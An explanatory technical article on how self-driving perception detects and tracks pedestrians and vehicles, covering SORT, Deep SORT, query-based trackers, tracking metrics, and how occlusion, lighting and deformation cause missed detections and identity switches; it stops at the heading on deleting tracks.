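# How occlusion, lighting change and object deformation cause detection and tracking failures in autonomous driving

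## How does a self-driving car detect and track the objects around it?

A self-driving car uses object detection to find the people and vehicles around it, and multi-object tracking to follow each one over time. Detection works on a single sensor frame, such as one camera image or one laser scan, and gives each object it finds a box, a class (pedestrian, car, cyclist) and a confidence score. Tracking links these detections over time so that each object keeps one identity. The car's later decisions depend on both steps. It cannot brake for a pedestrian the detector missed, and it has no speed estimate for a pedestrian it has only just started tracking.

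Detection and tracking are both harder when objects hide one another (occlusion), when the light is poor or changes (illumination change), or when objects, especially walking people, change shape (deformation). The effect of each condition depends on how the software works, so fuller definitions come at the end of this section.

### From the sensor to the planner

As a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian walking towards the kerb, up to three kinds of sensor register her. A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction, which gives fine detail but no direct measure of distance. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a cloud of points in three dimensions. It works at night because it supplies its own light. Radar does much the same with radio waves. Its picture is far coarser, but the frequency shift of the echo shows how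 fast an object is approaching or receding.

A detector, nowadays a neural network trained on labelled examples, turns each frame into a list of boxes. It usually proposes several boxes for one person, so a step called non-maximum suppression deletes any box that overlaps strongly with one that has a higher confidence score. The tracker then attaches the remaining box to a track, a running record of one object's identity, position, size and velocity. Velocity can't be measured from a single camera image, so the tracker needs a series of linked positions to estimate that a pedestrian is walking at, say, 1.4 metres per second.

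Motion forecasting predicts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. The simplest method extends the track in a straight line, which puts this pedestrian 4.2 metres further on after three seconds. If the car's lane begins two metres ahead of her, she will be in it by then, so the planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, should slow the car down. If her track had started in the latest frame with a velocity of zero, the same calculation would have predicted that she would stay on the pavement. More elaborate models also use the road layout and the movements of others, but they too generally start from the recent track.

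### One cycle of a basic tracker

According to Yang, Shim and colleagues in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (2026), the dominant design is tracking-by-detection, which detects objects in each frame and then links the detections into tracks. The simplest example is SORT, which *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016) introduced for pedestrians in ordinary video. Yang and colleagues still used it as their experimental baseline ten years later. SORT works with flat boxes in the image, measured in pixels. It repeats the same cycle for every frame, using only past and current frames, as a moving car must.

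The cycle begins with the detector's output. SORT keeps only pedestrian detections with a confidence above 50%. This removes many false alarms, but also some low-confidence detections of real people.

Next, SORT uses a Kalman filter to predict where each existing track should now be. The filter predicts an object's next state from a motion model and corrects the prediction with each measurement. The state holds seven numbers, (u, v, s, r, u̇, v̇, ṡ), where u and v are the pixel coordinates of the box's centre, s is its area, r is its ratio of width to height, and the dotted terms are rates of change per frame. The motion model assumes constant velocity, so the prediction is u + u̇, v + v̇ and s + ṡ. The ratio r has no rate of change because SORT treats it as fixed. If the pedestrian's box has its centre at u = 600 and has been moving right at 4 pixels a frame, the filter predicts u = 604.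 The filter also keeps a variance for each estimate, which measures how uncertain the estimate is and grows with every frame without a detection.

SORT then uses intersection over union (IoU) to measure how well each predicted box fits each new detection. IoU is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the new detection is centred at 606, two pixels to the right of the prediction. The overlap is 38 × 100 = 3,800 square pixels, the total area is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,800 = 4,200, and the IoU is 0.90. Boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

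Data association is the step that decides which new detection belongs to which existing track. The match is obvious with one pedestrian but may not be with two. Suppose A and B walk so close together that their boxes overlap, and the car turns slightly to the right, which shifts both of them left in the image by a quarter of a box width. A's predicted box may now overlap B's new detection (IoU 0.7) more than A's own (0.6), while B's predicted box overlaps B's detection by 0.6 and A's by only 0.2. A rule that takes the best pair first would match A to B's detection and B to A's, for a total IoU of 0.9. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total, here 1.2, so both pedestrians keep their identities. SORT also rejects any pair whose IoU falls below a fixed minimum.

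For each matched pair, the Kalman filter corrects the prediction by taking a weighted average of the prediction and the measurement. For a single coordinate, the measurement's weight is K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the detector's measurement. The corrected position is the prediction plus K times the difference between measurement and prediction. If P = 6 and R = 4, then K = 0.6. The pedestrian's centre was predicted at 604 and measured at 606, so its corrected position is 604 + 0.6 × 2 = 605.2. The filter also raises her estimated velocity slightly, because she moved further than predicted. A track without a matching detection keeps its uncorrected prediction.

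A detection that matches no track starts a new track. SORT sets the new track's velocity to zero and gives that velocity a large variance, since one box carries no information about motion. The track must then collect further detections during a probation period, which stops many brief false alarms from becoming tracks. SORT deletes a track after a set number of frames without a detection. In the original experiments that number was one, so a pedestrian hidden behind a lamp post for a single frame would return under a new identity.

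This was a deliberate choice. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* treats occlusion as too rare to justify the extra complexity of handling it, and acknowledges that constant velocity is a poor model of how people move. Its simplicity made SORT fast, with the tracking step running at 260 frames per second on one processor core. The experiments also showed how much a tracker depends on its detector. Replacing an older pedestrian detector with a neural network raised SORT's MOTA, a standard tracking score, from 15.1% to 34.0%. The score more than doubled even though identity switches rose from 224 to 274. That rise does not prove that the linking got worse, because the new detector found more people for the tracker to confuse.

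A car needs positions in metres, and driving systems can run the same kind of cycle in three dimensions. *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) describes one such tracker, which moves each object forward using its estimated velocity, compares object centres on the ground plane, and assigns detections greedily, best pair first. This cruder assignment probably does less harm on the ground plane than in the image, since two people whose boxes overlap on camera may stand several metres apart.

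### Adding appearance

SORT does not use a person's appearance to track them. Wojke, Bewley and Paulus (2017) added this information in Deep SORT, the tracker they presented in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric*. A neural network converts the image inside each box into an appearance embedding, a list of 128 numbers that describes how the object looks. They trained the network to tell people apart using more than 1.1 million images of 1,261 pedestrians, so two pictures of the same person should yield similar lists.

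Deep SORT compares two embeddings by scaling each to length one and computing their cosine distance, which is one minus their dot product. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and larger for a worse one. Each track stores its last 100 embeddings, and Deep SORT uses the smallest distance between any of them and the new detection's embedding. A pedestrian who turned sideways a moment ago can therefore still match an older view of herself.

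Deep SORT still uses position to rule out matches. It rejects any pair in which the detection lies too far from the Kalman prediction, measured in standard deviations, with a cut-off that should admit 95% of correct pairs. In the published test, it ranked the remaining pairs by appearance alone and kept an unmatched track for up to 30 frames, compared with one frame in SORT. Identity switches on MOT16, a pedestrian-tracking benchmark, fell by 45%. However, Wojke and colleagues noticed that keeping tracks longer also allowed stray detections on fixed parts of the scene to join into stable, stationary false tracks. In a car, a false track like this could cause unnecessary braking.

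### Trackers that carry queries forward

A newer family of trackers uses queries to link detections across frames inside the neural network. A query is a list of numbers that the network compares with the features of the whole image to output one box and one class. *TrackFormer* (Meinhardt, Kirillov and colleagues, 2021) uses a fixed set of object queries to find people who have just appeared. When an object query finds a person, its output becomes a track query, which the network processes with the next frame and adjusts to the person's new position. The track query keeps the person's identity, so no separate matching step is necessary. *MOTR* (2021) similarly joins the previous frame's track queries to a set of learned detection queries and decodes them together.

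How far this departs from the older design is debatable. *Beyond the Survey* (2026) argues that such networks still detect and associate, and still need rules for starting and ending tracks. The way these networks handle lost objects supports this view. TrackFormer keeps processing a lost query for a limited number of frames, and Meinhardt and colleagues concede that this cannot bridge a long occlusion in which the object moves far. The tracker in *TAQ-MOTR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps lost queries up to a limit, then permanently retires the identity, so a pedestrian who returns later gets a new one.

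Liu and colleagues also point to a weakness that SORT does not share. During training, objects that already have track queries provide no positive examples for the detection queries. The detection queries therefore learn from few examples and may miss new objects. To address this, they add a branch, used only in training, that must detect every object in the frame.

### Four kinds of error

Evaluators compare any tracker's boxes with hand-drawn boxes and usually accept a match when the IoU is at least 0.5. A miss is a real object with no matching box in a given frame, and a false alarm is a box with no matching real object. An identity switch occurs when a real object's track number changes, for example when pedestrian 7 becomes pedestrian 12. Fragmentation occurs when tracking of an object stops and later resumes. One short occlusion can cause misses while a pedestrian is out of sight, then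 fragmentation when tracking resumes, and also an identity switch if it resumes under a new number.

Fragmentation does not mean the same thing in every paper. *MOTChallenge* (Dendorfer, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) defines it as above, but *Performance Measures and a Data Set for Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking* (Ristani, Solera and colleagues, 2016) uses the term for what most others call an identity switch. Anyone comparing counts from different papers has to check which meaning each paper uses.

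### Three scores and one identity switch

Bernardin and Stiefelhagen (2008), in *Evaluating Multiple Object Tracking Performance*, combined three of the four errors into multiple object tracking accuracy:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + identity switches) / true boxes

Each total covers the whole video. A perfect tracker scores 1, and a tracker that makes more errors than there are true boxes scores below zero. Fragmentation lowers the score only through the frames in which the tracker misses the object.

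IDF1, which Ristani and colleagues introduced, measures how consistently tracks keep the right identity over their whole length. It pairs each real object with at most one track for the entire video, choosing the pairs that leave the fewest boxes unexplained. Boxes on which a pair agrees are correct identifications (IDTP). The true boxes left over are IDFN, and the tracker's boxes left over are IDFP:

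IDF1 = 2 × IDTP / (2 × IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

*HOTA* (Luiten, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) introduced a score designed to weigh detection and association about equally. It is the square root of the product of a detection score and an association score. The detection score is the number of correct boxes divided by the sum of correct boxes, misses and false alarms. The association score is an average over all correct boxes. Each correct box is scored by looking at all the boxes in the video that belong to the same person or the same track, and calculating the share that belong to both. The final HOTA score is averaged over 19 IoU thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95, so that it also rewards boxes that fit tightly.

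Suppose a video shows one pedestrian for 100 frames. The tracker draws a perfect box around her in every frame but changes her ID number once, after frame 50. MOTA counts one error in 100 boxes, so it is 0.99. IDF1 matches her to only one of the two resulting tracks, so 50 boxes are correct, 50 true boxes are unmatched and 50 of the tracker's boxes are surplus, which gives 100 / 200 = 0.50. HOTA is the square root of the product of the detection score, 1, and the association score, 0.5, which is 0.71.

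| One pedestrian, perfect boxes | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 frames, one switch halfway | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 100 frames, one switch after frame 90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 10 frames, one switch halfway | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 100 frames, one missed frame, no switch | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

MOTA gives an identity switch the same weight as one missed box, and misses are far more common. Luiten and colleagues found that for the ten leading trackers on the MOT17 benchmark in April 2020, detection errors outweighed switches by about 99 to 1 on average. In the third row, the same walk is filmed at a tenth of the frame rate, and the same mistake lowers MOTA by ten times as much.

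The value of IDF1 depends on when the tracker switches labels. Bernardin and Stiefelhagen had considered a measure of this type and rejected it for that reason, because they thought a single mistake should count the same whenever it occurs. Ristani and colleagues reply that different users need different measures. Airport security staff following a suspect, for example, want the right label for as much of the time as possible, so they would prefer a tracker that flips between two labels seven times but is right over 83% of the route to one that switches once and is right over 67%.

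Luiten and colleagues argue that a driving assistance system must above all find every pedestrian and avoid false alarms, and that short-term forecasting needs an object's recent movement, unmixed with anyone else's, more than it needs a lifelong identity. This seems right for a pedestrian whom the tracker renumbered ten seconds ago and has followed steadily since. The switch lowers her IDF1 but now does the car little harm. At the moment of the switch, however, it can matter more if the new track starts with a velocity of zero, as in SORT. A track that slides from one person to another is worse because it carries over the first person's velocity, and MOTA can fail to penalize that error at all. In a two-frame example from Luiten and colleagues, a tracker gives one number to two different people, each visible in only one of the frames, and gets a perfect MOTA of 1.0.

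### Occlusion, illumination change and deformation

Occlusion happens when another object or part of the scene partly or fully hides an object, as when a parked van covers a pedestrian up to the shoulders. The usual measure is the visibility ratio, the share of an object's bounding box that is neither occluded nor cut off by the image border. Dendorfer and colleagues give a visibility level for every pedestrian in their more recent benchmarks, so researchers can sort errors by how much of the person was visible.

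Illumination change is a difference in the amount, direction or colour of light, and includes darkness, glare and shadow. The light can change during a drive, or it can differ from the light in the detector's training images. For example, a detector trained mostly on daylight images encounters an illumination change at night, even under steady street lighting.

Deformation is a change in an object's own shape, such as a walking stride, a crouch, or the bending of an articulated bus. Someone measuring the object itself from all sides would record a new shape. Deformation is easy to confuse with changes that occur only in the image. When a car turns at a junction, the image shows first its rear and then its side, so its bounding box may double in width although the car has not changed shape. When a pedestrian walks out of the camera's view, the box narrows because the image border crops it.

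These causes all affect a tracker like SORT in the same way. The box's proportions change, but the motion model holds them fixed, so the IoU between the predicted and detected boxes falls. The remedies differ. Tracking in three dimensions removes much of the effect of viewpoint, because a turning car keeps the same length and width in metres, but a bending bus does change its outline on the road. Cropping stops being a problem where a neighbouring camera covers the missing part.

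Researchers have paid less attention to object deformation than to occlusion and lighting change. *In Pursuit of Many*, a review of tracking methods by Bashar, Islam and colleagues, discusses occlusion and lighting separately and links both to missed detections and confused identities. It mentions non-rigid deformation only briefly, alongside motion blur, under "Miscellaneous".

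## Why does a detector miss a partly hidden pedestrian or vehicle?

A pedestrian partly hidden behind a parked van is hard to detect because the van covers much of her body and appears in the image in its place. If she stands close to someone else, the software may detect her and then delete her bounding box as a duplicate. Lidar can't detect the hidden part of her either, because a laser pulse stops at the first solid surface it hits.

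### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

A neural-network detector converts an image into a grid of features, which are numbers that summarise the patterns around each point, and uses them to predict objects' classes and bounding boxes. When a pedestrian stands in the open, most features inside her box come from her body. When a car covers her legs, the lower features come from its bonnet and headlights, so the network has fewer features to recognise her by, and some of those in her box indicate a car instead. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *DensePed-Lite* that detectors combine features at several scales, and that occlusion can make these inconsistent, with the finest scales capturing pieces of an outline and the coarsest only background.

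Contamination from an obstacle is easier to demonstrate with distance than with class. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) used a single camera image to estimate a pedestrian's distance both from the height of the person's box and from a depth network's reading of the nearest surface inside that box. For a fully visible pedestrian, box height gave 10.5 metres and the depth network gave 10.7. For a partly hidden one, box height gave 20.8 metres and the depth network gave 13.6, because the nearest surface belonged to the obstacle in front.

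Detection also depends on which part of the body the obstacle covers. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in European cities, with labels showing which joints were visible. With a confidence cut-off of 25%, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. A hidden hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points, a hidden shoulder, elbow or wrist by 12.2, and a hidden eye, ear or nose by 4.7. This suggests a particular risk for people who step out between parked cars, which cover the legs first. However, the results do not prove that legs matter more than heads, because the labels also count a joint as hidden when the person's own body covers it. For example, someone facing away has hidden eyes and a hidden nose even with no obstacle in the way.

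In many of these misses, the detector finds the object but with too little confidence. YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector in the same test, missed 5.5% of all pedestrians when every box counted, 18.9% with a confidence cut-off of 25% and 51.3% with a cut-off of 75%. Some of the extra matches at the lowest setting may be due to chance, but a tracker such as SORT cannot use the rest because it discards every box below 50%. Bashar and colleagues note that some newer trackers keep low-confidence boxes for this reason.

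### How suppression deletes a real person

Non-maximum suppression assumes that two strongly overlapping boxes show the same object. Suppose that two pedestrians have boxes of equal height and equal width w, and that one box lies a distance d to the side of the other. The boxes share a strip of width w − d and together cover a width of w + d. The height cancels, so:

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

This equals 0.5 when d is a third of w. With a threshold of 0.5 and boxes 60 pixels wide, the software deletes the less confident box whenever the two are less than 20 pixels apart. People standing side by side and facing the camera are rarely that close in the image, but two people easily can be when one stands behind the other, or when they cross the road together and the car views them from the side. The difference in distance barely reduces the overlap, since a person 21 metres away has a box only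 5% smaller than the same person at 20 metres.

The deleted box will often be the one around the person behind, because occlusion tends to lower the detector's confidence. Wang and colleagues describe another case, in which only a person's head is visible. The detector may be confident that it has found a person but place the box badly, and that box can then suppress a better one.

Raising the overlap (IoU) threshold t helps the software keep separate boxes for pedestrians who are close together. For two boxes of width w, the software deletes the second when the distance d between their centres is less than w(1 − t)/(1 + t). If the boxes are 60 pixels wide, raising t from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces this distance from 20 pixels to about 11. The software then keeps the box of a second pedestrian 15 pixels away, but it also keeps a surplus box drawn 15 pixels off centre on a pedestrian who is alone.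 The IoU is 0.6 in both cases, so overlap alone cannot distinguish them. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) measured this trade-off on videos of crowds. Each increase in the threshold let the detector find more people but also added high-confidence false alarms.

Suppression would remove some correct detections even if the detector were perfect. *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?* (2020) applied suppression to the hand-drawn ground-truth boxes in CrowdHuman, a collection of crowd photographs, and only 95% of the boxes remained.

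Street scenes are less crowded than CrowdHuman images. *Detection in Crowded Scenes* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) counted an average of 2.40 overlaps with an IoU above 0.5 per CrowdHuman image, but only 0.32 per image in CityPersons, a dataset of pedestrians photographed from a car in European cities. CityPersons images contain 6.5 people on average, so wrongful suppression probably accounts for a small share of misses in ordinary traffic. It will matter more at a busy crossing or outside a stadium.

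### How much lidar loses

Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, measured how much partly hiding a car reduces the number of lidar points it returns. They placed a lidar 1.5 metres above the ground beside a straight road and drove a car past it, once in the open and once behind a stationary car. They tested four lidars, with 16, 32, 80 and 128 laser beams. For each position they calculated an occlusion ratio, 1 − (points with the obstacle / points without it). A car that returns 2,000 points in the open and 400 when partly hidden has a ratio of 0.8.

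In partly occluded frames, the median loss of points was 52% for the 16-beam sensor, 90% for the 32-beam, 80% for the 80-beam and 78% for the 128-beam. The 16-beam sensor, the cheapest, lost the smallest share but had few points to begin with. At the worst moments, the 16- and 32-beam sensors returned between a handful and a few dozen points. The 80- and 128-beam sensors sometimes kept tens to hundreds, but fell to single digits in some frames. Cui and colleagues found that even a human annotator could not reliably determine a target's size, position and direction from one frame with fewer than about 40 points.

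Distance makes this worse. In the same experiments, a bicycle 20 metres away returned about as many points as a car at 40 metres, so at equal distances a bicycle has fewer points to lose when something blocks part of it. A lower sensor also leaves a longer stretch of road without lidar returns behind a car. The stretch was 10.0 metres long for a sensor mounted at 1.5 metres and 4.6 metres long for one at 2.5 metres. A standing adult there might still show a head and shoulders, but a small child might not show at all. These were roadside sensors, and the exact figures will differ for one on a moving car, but the geometry is the same.

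### Boxes around the whole body or the visible part

When an obstacle hides half of a person, annotators must decide whether the training box should cover the whole body or only the visible part. A box around the visible part contains less background and overlaps less with the neighbours' boxes, but its size depends on how much the obstacle hides. This matters when a single-camera system estimates distance from box height. It can use z = fS/h, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, S is the person's real height and h is the height of the box. If a wall hides the lower half of a pedestrian 20 metres away, h halves and the estimate becomes 40 metres. As she walks out from behind the wall, her box grows and the estimate falls, so she appears to move quickly towards the car.

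CityPersons and KITTI, an older driving dataset, both avoid this by using full-body boxes. The annotator estimates where the hidden parts are, and the detector must learn to do the same. This makes the training examples ambiguous, because a patch of car bonnet can lie inside a "pedestrian" box in one image while an almost identical patch is background in another. When one person stands behind another, the candidate boxes around them also have nearly the same features, yet the detector is trained to predict the first person from one candidate and the second person from another. Chu and colleagues consider this difficulty fundamental.

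The choice also affects what counts as a miss. A box drawn exactly around the visible part has an IoU with the full-body box that equals the visibility ratio. If 40% of a pedestrian is visible, that IoU is 0.4, and the usual evaluation records both a miss and a false alarm even though the detector located the pedestrian. Onyenweaku and colleagues checked how often YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, drew short boxes on KITTI. The typical box had the right height at every level of occlusion, but 15% of the boxes for largely occluded pedestrians were more than 10% too short, compared with 1% for visible pedestrians. The true share is probably higher because they examined only boxes that had matched a real pedestrian.

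### Detection at different degrees of occlusion

KITTI's annotators labelled each object by eye as fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded or unknown. In tests by Onyenweaku and colleagues, YOLOv8x missed 3% of visible pedestrians, 10% of partly occluded ones and 27% of largely occluded ones.

Researchers using the CityPersons dataset usually test on pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and divide them by visibility ratio into "bare" (at least 0.90), "partial" (0.65 to 0.90) and "heavy" (below 0.65). They report a log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over nine confidence settings, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) collected the results of ten detectors published between 2018 and 2022 in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*. CSP, from 2019, had a miss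 rate of 7.3% on bare pedestrians, 10.4% on partial and 49.3% on heavy. F2DNet, from 2022, had the lowest miss rate on the heavy group, at 32.6%. These detectors therefore missed only slightly more pedestrians under light occlusion, but many more when a larger part of the body was hidden.

In the same work, Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors of their own and measured separately how often these missed clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, roughly the distance a car needs to brake from 30 km/h. With the confidence cut-off set low enough, no detector missed more than 0.29% of them, or one in 348. This cut-off also produced at least about one false alarm for every two images.

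Recent detectors still miss many pedestrians. Wang and colleagues found that current small models, which can run quickly on modest hardware, detected only 50% to 53% of CityPersons pedestrians. A larger model with 9.4 million parameters detected 54%. These figures also include distant pedestrians, so occlusion is not the only cause of the misses.

*ALIGN* (Baek, Jang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures for vehicles. It reports tests of CMT-Large, a detector that combines cameras with lidar, on the driving dataset nuScenes. The scores below are average precision, which rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms, up to a maximum of 100. A detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the object's true centre.

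| Share of object visible | Cars | Buses | Trucks | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 93.5 | 81.4 | 67.1 | 92.7 |
| 60–80% | 79.3 | 65.5 | 40.4 | 71.0 |
| 40–60% | 64.8 | 43.3 | 15.8 | 64.0 |
| 0–40% | 49.7 | 15.5 | 8.4 | 56.8 |

Occlusion harms detection of buses and trucks most, probably because a visible corner gives little indication of where the centre of a twelve-metre vehicle is, whereas a visible head and shoulder show a pedestrian's position quite well. The least visible group contains 19% of the labelled objects.

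Occlusion may not explain the whole drop in average precision. Occluded objects also tend to be further away. On KITTI, occluded pedestrians were on average 16.9 metres from the camera, compared with 13.2 metres for visible ones. Average precision can also fall when a group contains fewer real objects, because the same number of false alarms then makes up a larger share of the detections.

### Training for occlusion

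One simple remedy is to blank out parts of the training images so that the network learns to detect objects from the parts that remain visible. Onyenweaku and colleagues found that this raised average precision on KITTI's hard cases by 4.1 points. A similar method on CityPersons lowered the score for hard cases by 0.4. They also tried feeding estimated depth into the detector and adding an attention module that gives more weight to visible parts. Both changes lowered accuracy, but they tested the attention module only once.

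The choice of training data had a much larger effect. On 350 street images from Lagos, a detector trained on KITTI scored 44.8, and the same design trained on CityPersons scored 73.6. Khoshkdahan and colleagues' results fit this pattern. MGAN, a detector designed for occluded pedestrians, missed 41.9% of people at a cut-off of 25%, and hidden ankles raised its miss rate by more than 30 points. A version of Cascade R-CNN, a general design, was trained on several large datasets in turn. It missed 5.6%, and hidden ankles added about 6 points. The two detectors also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a special module for occlusion does not seem to make up for narrow training.

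Wang and colleagues instead adjust the confidence score. Their network estimates a range of possible positions for each edge of the box, and the method subtracts a penalty from the score that grows with the width of that range. A box confidently labelled "person" but with uncertain edges becomes less likely to suppress a better box. Together with two changes to how the network combines features, this raised the share of people found from 67.8% to 71.3% on CrowdHuman, but only from 51.3% to 52.9% on CityPersons. The share of detections that were false alarms did not increase on either dataset.

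### Softer suppression, or none

Soft-NMS reduces the confidence of an overlapping box without deleting it. Adaptive-NMS raises the threshold where the detector estimates that people stand close together. *NOH-NMS* (2020) estimates where a neighbour is likely to be and suppresses less there. Its tests compared all three with ordinary suppression on CrowdHuman, using the same underlying detector:

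| Method | Average precision | People found | Log-average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary suppression | 85.1 | 87.8% | 44.7% |
| Soft-NMS | 86.4 | 90.6% | 44.6% |
| Adaptive-NMS | 87.1 | 89.2% | 45.0% |
| NOH-NMS | 89.0 | 92.9% | 43.9% |

The third column shows a clear improvement and the last shows hardly any. The log-average miss rate heavily penalizes confident false alarms, so much of the gain seems to come from people the detector finds only with low confidence.

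*NMS by Representative Region* (2020) describes a detector that predicts a full-body box and a visible-part box for each person. Non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate detections, then compares only the visible-part boxes. Two people may have almost the same full-body box while their visible parts barely overlap, so the detector keeps both. Duplicate detections of one person still cover the same visible part, so the detector removes all but one.

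Chu and colleagues predict two people from each candidate box and do not let predictions from the same box suppress each other. The network therefore does not have to produce different outputs from nearly identical features. On CrowdHuman, the method raised average precision by 4.9 points and recall of people in crowded positions by 8.9 percentage points. On CityPersons, average precision rose by only 0.9 points, as expected given that strong overlaps are rare there.

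A more radical solution is to train the detector not to produce duplicates. During training, only one prediction per object counts as correct and the rest count as errors, so the network learns to give surplus boxes low scores. DETR, an early detector of this kind, found only 82.7% of the people in the crowded scenes of CrowdHuman, while a conventional detector with suppression found 94.2%, according to *End-to-End Object Detection with Fully Convolutional Network* (2020). The new design in that paper found 96.5%, more than the 95.1% of true boxes that remain when suppression is applied to them. These percentages are far higher than those of Wang and colleagues on the same dataset, most likely because they include boxes with very low confidence.

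Suppression matters less in the newest designs. When *Order Matters* (2026) added it to detectors that already work without it, average precision on CrowdHuman changed by between −0.3 and +0.2 points, depending on the threshold. Better handling of competing predictions inside the network raised average precision by 0.8 to 1.1 points. But neither change restores the visual evidence that occlusion hides. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) describes how the YOLO26 and YOLO27 models reduce the need for suppression, but cautions that this alone does not resolve severe occlusion. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the smallest YOLO26 model found 49.6% of CityPersons pedestrians, slightly fewer than the 51.3% found by its predecessor, YOLO11.

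### Filling in what one frame lacks

Many detectors that combine cameras and lidar first look for places with a strong response, then search for objects there. A partly hidden object gives a weak response, so the detector may never search its location. Baek and colleagues instead choose where to search by outlining objects in the camera image, finding the lidar points inside each outline, and moving the estimated position back from the visible surface to the object's likely centre. Averaged over ten classes, this raised the score by 1.4 points for objects less than 40% visible and by 0.7 for those at least 80% visible. For the least visible cars, the score rose from 49.7 to 51.1, still more than 40 points below the score for cars in plain view.

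Other methods reconstruct the missing shape. *Intrinsic-feature-guided 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes one of these, BtcDet, which mirrors the visible half of an object to approximate the rest. This suits cars, which are symmetrical, better than a person in mid-stride.

It may also be enough for the car to know that something is blocking its view, so that it can allow for more uncertainty. Onyenweaku and colleagues used the disagreement between their two distance estimates as a warning sign of occlusion. Without training on occlusion labels, this method correctly identifies the occluded pedestrian in about 91% of pairs containing one heavily occluded and one visible pedestrian from KITTI. They tested it only on pedestrians in daylight, and it can't flag the 27% of largely occluded pedestrians that the detector misses.

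Combining several frames can reveal parts of an object that are hidden in a single frame. A car travelling at 10 metres per second moves five metres in half a second, which may be enough to see past the edge of a van. *AutoExpert* (2025), a system for labelling lidar recordings automatically, merges successive scans and refines the boxes by tracking, and it improved most on distant objects and on those less than 20% visible. Merging works best for stationary objects. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 0.7 metres in half a second, more than the width of her body, so her points smear unless the software corrects for her motion. The correction requires an estimate of her velocity, and therefore a track.

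## Why does a tracker lose or confuse objects that pass out of sight?

When a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, the detector stops finding her, and the tracker has to estimate her position from where she was last seen and how fast she was moving. The estimate usually gets worse with every frame. If she reappears too far from the predicted place, or too late, the tracker treats her as someone new. If another person is close to the predicted place, the tracker may assign her track to that person.

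### From a velocity error to a lost match

Suppose a tracker running at 10 frames per second has estimated the pedestrian's speed at 1.4 metres per second, and she slows to 1.1 once she is behind the van. In each frame without a detection, the Kalman filter moves her predicted box forward by 14 centimetres while she moves 11. The velocity error of 0.3 m/s therefore adds 3 centimetres of position error per frame. For two boxes of width w that are a distance et apart (velocity error times time hidden), the overlap formula from the previous section gives:

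IoU = (w − et) / (w + et)

The IoU falls to zero when et equals w and stays there. For a box 0.6 metres wide, it is 0.33 after one second and zero after two.

The filter's estimate of its uncertainty also grows. If P is the variance of her position at the last detection and V is the variance of her velocity, the position variance after t seconds is roughly P + t²V. This formula ignores the extra noise the filter adds in every frame and assumes the position and velocity errors are independent. The last column below uses standard deviations of 0.1 m for position and 0.3 m/s for velocity.

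| Time hidden | Position error | IoU | 95% range around the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.15 m | 0.60 | ±0.35 m |
| 1 s | 0.30 m | 0.33 | ±0.62 m |
| 2 s | 0.60 m | 0 | ±1.19 m |
| 3 s | 0.90 m | 0 | ±1.78 m |

After two seconds, the pedestrian is still well inside the range that the filter's variance allows. But a tracker such as SORT can't match her, because IoU measures only how much the predicted and detected boxes overlap, without accounting for the uncertainty.

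The velocity error often begins before she disappears. As she walks behind the van, the front of her visible part stays at the van's edge while her back keeps moving at 1.4 m/s. If the detector draws its box around only the visible part, the centre of the box moves at 0.7 m/s. This lasts about 0.4 seconds, or four frames, which provide the last measurements the filter receives before she is hidden. A detector that draws full-body boxes avoids most of this error, provided it estimates the hidden part well.

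A tracker that follows objects in the image must also account for the camera's movement. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 0.6 metres wide and 20 metres away is 30 pixels wide. If the car begins to turn at 10 degrees per second while she is hidden, the image shifts by about 176 pixels per second, so the predicted box misses her completely within a fifth of a second. Camera motion compensation estimates how far the background has shifted between frames and moves the predicted boxes by the same amount. *Occlusion-Aware SORT* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that this compensation cut identity switches from 239 to 170 in tests on MOT17. A car that tracks objects in metres can instead subtract its own measured motion.

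### One detection and two tracks

A tracker is most likely to match a detection to the wrong person when one pedestrian passes behind another. Li and colleagues write a detected position as d = P + Δd and a predicted one as e = P + Δe, where P is the true position and Δd and Δe are errors. Partial occlusion increases the detection error, and repeated poor detections increase the prediction error. When two people of similar size almost coincide in the image, these small errors can determine which track each detection is assigned to.

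Suppose Ben and Anna are walking in the same direction, and Ben is nearer to the camera and hides most of Anna. Both boxes are 40 pixels wide. The tracker predicts Ben's centre at 600 and Anna's at 605, but the detector finds only Ben, at 603. His detection has an IoU of 37/43 = 0.86 with his predicted box and 38/42 = 0.90 with hers, so the tracker assigns it to Anna's track and leaves Ben's track unmatched. When Anna reappears, Ben's is the nearest unmatched track, so she receives his identity.

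### When to delete a track

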